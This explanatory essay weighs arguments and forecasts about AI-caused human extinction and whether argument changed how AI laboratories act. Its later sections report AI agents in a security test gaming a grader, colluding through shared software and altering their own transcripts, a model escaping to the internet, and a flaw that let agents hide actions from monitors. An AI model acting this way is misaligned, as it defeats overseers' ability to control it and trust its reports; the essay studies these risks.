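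One way to allow for such doubts is to estimate the chance that an argument's concepts fit the world separately from the risk if they do. Suppose that extinction is 95% likely if the concepts in MIRI's argument fit, and 10% likely if they don't. Someone who thinks the concepts have an even chance of fitting should put the risk at a little over 50%. To reach 90%, they would have to be about 94% sure that the concepts fit.

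This discount lowers very high estimates, but not to near zero. Someone who gave the concepts only a 10% chance of fitting would still estimate the risk at 18.5%. The forecaster, whose final estimate was about 10% by 2070, also admitted to criticizing a half-digested version of the worldview that perhaps nobody still held. S.K. argues that a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence, even with an 80% chance of utopia. Doubts about long chains of reasoning are therefore a much better reason to reject near-certainty about extinction than to reject caution.

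### The apocalypses that never came

In the April 2026 Palladium magazine essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, compares the fear of AI with a century of earlier fears. He finds that the public began to expect technology to destroy civilisation only after the First World War. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war that followed killed about 7% of Europe's people, much the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. People then expected nuclear explosions, fallout and a nuclear winter to destroy civilisation. Others feared overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that mass starvation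 would cause collapse in the 1970s.

In each case, Landau-Taylor argues, intellectuals show that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on much weaker grounds, and the public remembers the description without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually though nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the danger of superhuman AI was already an old and fairly obvious idea, and that the modern pessimists' contribution was to make it seem respectable to expect such AI soon. He acknowledges, though, that Yudkowsky avoids giving dates.

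He grants that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. His list also includes some warnings that may have helped. He says that wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and that substitutes replaced the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. If people did these things partly out of fear, the improvements that followed don't show that the fear was unwarranted.

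It is also hard to learn about extinction risk from history, because only survivors can record it. If a thousand planets each went through five scares, and every scare had a 20% chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 330 planets would survive. Their historians would all report five false alarms, just as they would if the scares had been harmless.

But this applies only to disasters that leave no survivors, and most of the predictions in Palladium were of lesser ones. A famine that killed a third of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses. Lesser disasters are also evidence about the risk of extinction if the same causes produce both. Suppose each scare had a 5% chance of killing everyone and a separate 30% chance of killing only a tenth of humanity. A planet that survived five scares would have just a 15% chance of having avoided the lesser disaster every time. If both risks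 were a tenth as large, that chance would be 86%. The absence of such disasters is therefore fairly good evidence that the earlier scares were less dangerous than people feared.

This evidence is weaker for AI as MIRI describes it. On MIRI's theory, an AI too weak to take over can do only limited harm, while one strong enough to take over kills everyone, so there may be few medium-sized disasters to observe first. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually, as Barnett and colleagues do, can learn more from how the early stages go.

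Even at face value, the record of failed predictions can't justify complete confidence that the latest one is false. Palladium describes eight popular scares before AI. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the cases observed. With eight failed predictions and no successful ones, it gives the ninth a 10% chance of coming true. But the rule treats all nine as comparable, and AI may be much more or much less dangerous than population growth was.

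### Who gains from alarm

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, several critics asked why so many people believed in extinction at all. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the companies' warnings a "human extinction humble brag". Like O'Connell, he thinks the warnings help to attract investment. He says rivals have to join in, because if Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of extinction and Dario Amodei of Anthropic didn't, OpenAI would appear to have the better models. He also blames bubbles in which pessimists mostly hear from one another, and audiences that reward alarming claims with attention. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports a related complaint from the linguist Emily Bender, who had told the BBC in May that these "unsubstantiated claims of power" draw attention away from environmental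 destruction and exploited workers.

Ball thinks the companies have fooled themselves. By his account, they drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding. They now seem to believe the myth, and so conclude that anything they invent must be uniquely dangerous. He was dismayed that journalists assumed the people making AI must know best and rarely asked where the warnings came from.

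Ball's explanation fits the evidence better than a plain sales trick does. The writer Cal Newport quotes Hubinger as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which would be an odd way to attract customers. According to Fortune, more than 1,100 employees, including Anthropic co-founders, signed July's open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Companies seldom advertise a product by asking the state to help slow its development. Palladium also claims that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk to create AI laboratories. If so, the fear came before the companies that now profit from it, which counts against the marketing theory.

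Sincere people can still share a mistaken belief. The forecaster who distrusted long chains of reasoning noticed that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for the danger, while no community had spent as long looking for arguments against it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million will usually work on something else. The people who stay become good at answering objections, as professional defenders of Christianity do, and they can defeat each newcomer's objection without ever weighing all the objections together. The forecaster also quoted a co-founder of CFAR who had left, and who said its workshops had a mostly hidden aim of making people scared of AI and possibly recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. But skill at answering objections doesn't show that a group is wrong, since biologists are also more practised than most creationists at arguing about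 evolution, and the biologists are right.

A motive for raising the alarm makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% hears a warning from a scientist with nothing to gain. If the scientist would be 90% likely to give that warning if the danger were real and 10% likely if it weren't, the person's estimate should rise to 50%. If the warning instead comes from a company that profits from fear, and the company would be 90% likely to give it if the danger were real and 80% likely if it weren't, the estimate should rise only to about 11%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from the founders of Mechanize, who profit if people are not afraid.

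Hamiel's one argument about the danger itself is that when he asks how AI would kill everyone, he gets vague stories or the answer that a sufficiently powerful AI would "figure it out", which he calls magic. This is a fair complaint against anyone who claims that a particular system will cause extinction within a few years. It is weaker against the general argument, because a person who can't name the chess engine Stockfish's winning move will still lose to it. Hamiel also cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which couldn't show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but couldn't rule it out. He objects that nobody ever rules out destruction, and that pessimists seize on tiny probabilities. But RAND's finding is compatible with a risk of one in a million or one in five, so it doesn't show that the probability is tiny.

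## How much confidence the forecasts deserve

A forecast of extinction combines a guess about when very capable AI will arrive with a guess about whether it will then kill everyone. Events have begun to test the guesses about arrival, but someone who predicts the date correctly could still be wrong about extinction.

People easily misstate a forecast's date when they repeat it. In September 2026 The Irish Times wrote that a researcher at Anthropic saw a more than 10% chance of everyone being dead by 2030. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, attributes the figure to Hubinger and gives the period as the next decade, which runs to 2036. If the risk over that decade were exactly 10% and spread evenly, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%.

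### What the pessimists expected, and when

The rumour at Asilomar in early 2017 was that human-level AGI would come in 5 to 15 years, or between 2022 and 2032. According to Taylor, MIRI's leaders thought everyone would probably die within 20 years, or by 2037. In 2022 Salamon allowed for anything from a couple of years to more than thirty, and Yudkowsky mostly avoided dates.

The early end of the Asilomar range has passed without an AGI that most forecasters would recognise, and the late end is still six years away. Other researchers have since moved towards the pessimists' dates. AI Impacts, where Grace works, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the first survey, they gave this an even chance of happening by 2061, and in the latest, by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026),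 an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The pessimists were therefore early to expect fast progress, though their dates could still be too soon.

Nine years of survival are weak evidence against the 20-year forecast. A pessimist who in 2017 gave extinction by 2037 a 70% chance, spread evenly over the period, would have thought survival until 2026 about 69% likely, while an optimist would have thought it nearly certain. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the pessimist a 41% chance. But if the pessimist had put nearly all the danger after 2030, survival so far would hardly count against them.

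Yudkowsky did give a figure for one nearer event, an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a November 2021 exchange with Christiano, he put the chance at 16% or more, while Christiano put it at about 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, but this is only one event.

*AI 2027*, the scenario of an undetected misaligned AI that S.K. cited against Barnett and colleagues, provides a longer test. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they had accepted a less likely story in exchange for detail. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)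 estimates that AI has since progressed at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

The group thinks it was right about the automation of coding in early 2026, and roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. But China had not merged its AI projects, the leading American companies had weaker security than the scenario expected, and the public was much less preoccupied with AI than it expected, at least on the survey measure the group had chosen. The forecasters are grading their own work, though they count the forecast about the public as their biggest error. Their record is good on the speed of progress and poorer on how people would respond to it, and does not yet cover the takeover.

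### Why the dates differ by decades

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier, assuming that only technical difficulty slows progress.

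The group's preferred method starts with how much AI speeds up programmers today. If they work twice as fast with AI, the speedup is 2. The group assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's middle guesses are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and a speedup of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of about May 2028. If the speedup today is only 1.04, roughly the lowest figure he thinks possible, the same calculation gives early 2030. A large error about today's speedup therefore moves the date by only about two years, but a slowdown in the doublings could move it by much more.

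The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, gets later dates from a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's tournament on world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves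 the date by which the experts' forecasts imply even odds to the late 2050s.

On 4 September 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

| Forecasters | What has to exist | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | AI that a company would keep over all its programmers | 2028 |
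| Metaculus users | AGI, as the site defines it | 2033 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI that outperforms top professionals at desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

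Both AI Impacts dates come from the same survey. A machine able to do every task should also be able to do every job, yet the researchers surveyed put the date for jobs 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey are not sure why. Some people think AGI already exists under a looser definition. In a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person already exists.

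Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is about as demanding as the panel's standard. But the project forecasts AGI much sooner because it expects automated coders to speed up the research that leads there.

The panel's forecasts of near-term AI progress may be too cautious. Some of them concerned the time horizon published by METR, an AI testing organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

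None of these dates is a forecast of extinction. An AI could become dangerous before it could do every job, for example if it were very good at hacking and persuasion but poor at plumbing. People could also keep control of an AI that did every job well.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagree about extinction can reach agreement through debate. It ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They made and revised forecasts over four stages, and were rewarded both for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

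A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. These were the median forecasts for 2100, with all the experts in the first two rows and only the AI specialists in the last two:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe from any cause** | 9% | 20% |
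| **Extinction from any cause** | 1% | 6% |
| **Catastrophe caused by AI** | 2.1% | 12% |
| **Extinction caused by AI** | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups hardly converged after months of debate and millions of words, and they disagreed most about AI. Karger and colleagues could not explain why the two sides changed each other's minds so little, even though both had reason to be persuasive and accurate. A later, smaller debate between 22 people chosen for their disagreement began with an even wider gap, with one side at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Even the specialists' estimates in 2022 were far below MIRI's, and below that of Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

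These forecasts are now four years old, and some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions answered, out of 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and long-text comprehension, the experts gave the actual results 2.2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

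If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they are little stronger as evidence than one result, and favour that view by perhaps 3 to 1.

That advantage concerns the speed of progress. Suppose a superforecaster reached her 0.38% estimate of extinction risk by giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 0.76% chance if it did. Even if she became certain that AGI was coming, her estimate would rise only to 0.76%. To reach the specialists' 3%, let alone MIRI's 90%, she would have to change her mind about what AGI would do, which an AI's mathematics scores don't show.

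Fast progress leaves less time to learn from failures, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how much danger FRI's panel thinks it adds. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that it causes a catastrophe, as the tournament defines it, by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the chance rises to 10%. So these experts think rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely, though still improbable.

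Accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by trusting whoever forecast best. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall, because both did badly on other subjects, such as the price of green hydrogen. A simple rule that predicted no change beat the typical individual, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who usually predicts that dramatic events won't happen will look skilled in most years, even if a disaster is coming.

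### What newer surveys add

In September 2026, AI Impacts published a survey it had conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, down from 15% in 2023, and the analysis included answers from 1,580 people. The median estimate of the chance of the worst outcome was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18%.

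The question in the 2023 survey had no deadline and covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher who expected everyone to live comfortably under the permanent rule of machines could therefore give a high figure without expecting anyone to die.

Nine in ten people didn't reply, and the worried may have been more likely to answer. Across the different versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 26% of all the people asked. A commenter on the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought such a strong selection effect was implausible for a survey presented as being about AI progress. The bias might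 also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

Selection is easier to see when people choose to attend an event. Before a Harvard event about the danger, the audience's median estimate was about 50% on nearly the same question. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews whose makers found current and former staff of AI laboratories mostly through personal contacts. One interviewee gave extinction about a 50% chance and another at least 10%, but the makers acknowledge that the group is unrepresentative.

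The word "catastrophe" causes similar trouble, because one forecast can sound far gloomier than another when it counts smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catastrophe was a disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion, and 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing one by 2030. FRI's panel counted only disasters that killed more than about 800 million people, and its median expert gave at most a 1% chance of one by 2030, even if progress was rapid.

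In September 2026, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He had long argued with Yudkowsky from the more hopeful side, so his warning is stronger evidence than the same words from a lifelong pessimist. But he gave no number, and "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%.

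### Whether such numbers mean anything

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a book about prediction, thinks we can learn little about the world from these forecasts. In The Irish Times she contrasts the superforecasters' 0.38% with the 30.5% chance that a group of nine forecasters gave of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. She writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" and that people's wishes influence them. She also thinks the forecasts do harm, since frightened people may become paralysed or give power to whoever promises safety.

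Some of the spread she describes comes from comparing forecasts about different events and dates. The tournament is better evidence for her point, because both groups answered the same question in the same months, read each other's reasons, and still differed by a factor of eight. There are also no past cases of AI extinction to check the forecasts against. A figure like 0.38% therefore looks far more precise than it is.

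People who decide what to do about AI still need some estimate of the risk, even if they never state it. A government that ignores the danger is acting as if the risk were negligible. Véliz makes a rough estimate herself when she says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

Some decisions require a more precise estimate than others. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the measure would save about 3 million lives on average if the risk is 0.38%, and 80 million if it is 10%. A measure with only minor drawbacks is worth taking in either case. But a ban on advanced AI that lasted for generations might also delay cures for common diseases, so whether it is worthwhile could easily depend on whether the risk is 0.38% or 10%.

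Distrusting every forecaster doesn't justify settling on the lowest figure either. As with the doubts about MIRI's concepts, even a little trust in MIRI raises the estimate. Someone who gives 5% weight to MIRI's 90% and 95% weight to another group's 1% gets about 5.5%.

### What should change minds by 2030

The clearest tests due by 2030 concern the speed of AI progress. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. A reader might consider his view and a slower one, which gives it a 10% chance, equally likely to be right. If the automated coder arrives by then, the reader should become 86% confident in the faster view. If it doesn't, their confidence should fall to 31%. It should fall less if governments or companies have deliberately slowed the work, since Halstead's forecast assumes they won't.

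Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would be much stronger evidence about which group to trust than a no. Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should favour the experts nine to one if Bostrom affirms it, but if he doesn't, their confidence in the experts should fall only from 50% to 48%.

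Answers from the experts on FRI's panel also imply about a 16% chance that an AI disaster will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. Such a disaster would probably make many people more afraid of extinction, but the panel thought it would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Neither requires an AI with goals of its own, so the disaster should do little to change sceptics' minds unless investigators found that an AI's own goals had caused it.

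Some AIs have already caused damage by pursuing the wrong goal. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to work out how the test was scored and beat it. Pessimists and their critics can both already explain such incidents, so more of them would add little evidence for either view.

A stronger test would be whether anybody catches an AI that has spent months secretly pursuing a goal its developers had tried to remove. Suppose pessimists put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 50%, and critics put it at 10%. The pessimists' figure is no higher because they expect a capable AI to hide well. If it happens, a critic who gave the pessimists' theory a 10% chance of being right should raise that to 36%. If it doesn't, a pessimist who was 90% sure of the theory should drop only to 83%.

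Better tools for reading an AI's goals could move the pessimists further. A method might reliably find goals that researchers have planted in a model, and then find no unintended ones in the most capable models of 2030. If pessimists had given this result a 10% chance and critics 70%, a pessimist at 90% should drop to 56%. But a pessimist might say that models too weak to take over would often show no unintended goals anyway, and give the result a 40% chance. That pessimist should then drop only to 84%.

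Both sides would therefore have to commit to their figures before anyone runs the test. Forecasters have tried something similar for the pace of AI research. In the pilot survey behind METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters said what they would expect to follow from various hypothetical results.

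## Whether argument has changed what AI developers do

The belief that nobody can persuade AI developers to stop in time is also a forecast, and it can now be checked against several years of evidence. Since 2023, the leaders of the largest laboratories have heard outsiders and their own staff argue many times that AI could cause human extinction.

AI developers can respond to the argument that AI may cause extinction by saying they believe it, by changing their spending and rules, or by slowing down. Doing one of these doesn't mean doing the next. A smoker can agree that cigarettes kill, and even pay extra for filters, without smoking any less. The pessimists mainly doubted that laboratories would slow down soon enough, so a chief executive who talks about extinction doesn't prove them wrong. But changes in belief and policy do count against the strongest version of their view, that good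 reasons make no difference to developers at all.

### The pessimists reconsider

Yudkowsky was one of the first AI developers to change course because of an argument. When he co-founded MIRI in 2000, he wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into the problem, he decided that he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. However, he had persuaded himself, and he had no investors or product to make the change harder.

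In March 2023 *Time* magazine published Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The next day an interviewer asked why he had proposed something that governments probably wouldn't adopt. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. He still thought that everyone was going to die, but he said of his assumption that a moratorium had no popular support, "maybe I assumed incorrectly".

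MIRI changed its strategy that year, and in 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but they had also found that the public and officials took the danger more seriously than they expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone present for their P(doom). MIRI's chief executive, who attended, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

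ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before Yudkowsky's article, so the same campaign might have had little effect in 2017. But MIRI had aimed most of its earlier outreach at technical people and had little evidence about how anyone else would react, so its pessimism about the public was partly a guess.

MIRI's view of the developers changed much less. MIRI (2024) aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It wanted to reach policymakers, their advisers and their constituents first. It also wanted to keep talking to highly technical people, who could hold its arguments to a high standard, but it didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts. It asked laboratories mainly to prepare an off switch. At least one person at MIRI disagreed with these priorities and expected to achieve more by influencing the laboratories' decision makers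 than by seeking regulation in the next one to three years.

Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, and it refused. Legislators usually compromise, and MIRI thought a law produced that way would be too weak to keep anyone alive. It believed they would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill their own children. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out of this plan and became a *New York Times* bestseller. At the end of 2025, MIRI said some members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but that it was not yet clear how much they would do in response.

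### Believing it and building anyway

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but none of the leading laboratories did. Two months later their chief executives signed the statement about the risk of extinction, which did not ask them to change what they were doing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) why he thought a pause had made little sense at the time. He wrote that the question had always been how anyone would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so trying to solve their alignment problems seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, and he thought an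 extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

This view was convenient for a man building a company in 2023, but he said what would make a slowdown worthwhile, and he changed his mind when he thought it had arrived. Someone who cared only about profit could have kept giving the old answer. Yudkowsky disagreed with him about the purpose of a pause as well as its timing. Answering the same question in 2023, Yudkowsky said that a few years would not be enough for alignment anyway, and that he wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent so that they could solve the problem later.

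Amodei seems to accept that the danger is real. According to The Irish Times, Coxon put the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade at about 10%, and Amodei publicly agreed. But Coxon did not have to persuade him, since Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic, and was haunted by the question of whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the chance of disaster is not fixed, because it depends on how people build and govern AI. Someone who reasons like this can accept every warning and still conclude that careful people ought to build AI themselves.

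Some pessimists therefore worry that their warnings encouraged people to develop AI. Palladium claims that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is true, argument led more people to become AI developers. Amodei's history supports this only in part. He says he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up the search for cures, and came to understand the risks soon afterwards. The warnings may have influenced what kind of company he founded more than his decision to become a developer. Yudkowsky's story about how Musk set off an arms race fits the worry better.

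Whether Anthropic made the danger worse depends on how it affected its rivals. Amodei hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A laboratory may be able to use such incentives to persuade a rival that would ignore an essay.

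The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the account of how competition for recruits spreads safety practices, but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set its example, which makes others race too. If even the best practices are far from adequate, as he believes, the example does not justify the added racing. Competition for staff also spreads some practices better than others. Publishing more safety tests can make a company more attractive to recruits, but few recruits will choose a company because its models have fallen behind.

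### A summer of incidents

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its safety policy's pledge to pause development. This was a clear example of what pessimists expected, since the company's leaders accepted the danger but withdrew a promise to act on it.

Within months the pressure began to shift toward slowing down. In July employees of AI companies signed their letter asking for a slowdown, "Pacing the Frontier". That month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents had found they could message one another through software their supposedly separate environments shared, and they later altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader. Coxon resigned in September, and soon afterwards Amodei published the first of his two essays.

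He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman and Musk both responded favourably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but President Trump refused to slow AI down.

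Amodei said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Both of these are events rather than arguments, which suggests that the pessimists were right to expect little from argument alone. But the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and Amodei admitted that it was easy to dismiss. It alarmed him because he asked what more capable agents would do if they were no better aligned, the question the pessimists had been asking for twenty years. Their arguments may have kept him from treating the attack as a security failure at a competitor, though he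 might have gone on accepting those arguments and building at full speed if the attack had not happened.

It is harder to tell how much the employees mattered. Amodei called his plan "pacing the frontier", the name of their letter, and linked to a website with the same name. He may have given in to pressure from his staff, who could easily find work elsewhere, or he may have agreed with them, as the Anthropic co-founders who signed the letter presumably did. He didn't mention Coxon's resignation as a reason, although a chief executive would have little wish to publicise it. If his staff did pressure him into the plan, argument still played a part, because someone had first persuaded them.

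OpenAI's pause in September is easier to explain as a response to a security failure than as a change of mind about extinction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October. A company has good reason to pause for repairs after such an escape, even if its leaders think the chance of extinction is zero. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful, since it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

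OpenAI did lose some training time to the pause, which lasted less than a month. The pause probably did not make the company's systems secure. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

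### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's next step, a delay in training, is better evidence about whether argument changes what developers do, because the company said that no incident had caused it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes a passage in which Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

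Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It also began waiting 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones, though staff could still use it for safety research during that time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

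Measured by spending and policy, this is a considerable change. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is a large sum for an inspection, but only a little over 1% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public in November.

The slowdown itself looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each measure would postpone dangerous AI. The median estimate for the six-week delay was only two or three days, which he thought was slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, then use what they have learned in the training run. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing, but said it would make up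 for only part of the delay.

Lifland estimates that waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the delay repeats with every generation. Amodei wants Congress to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
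|---|---|---|
| **14 days, as Anthropic is trying** | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| **60–90 days, as Amodei proposes** | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

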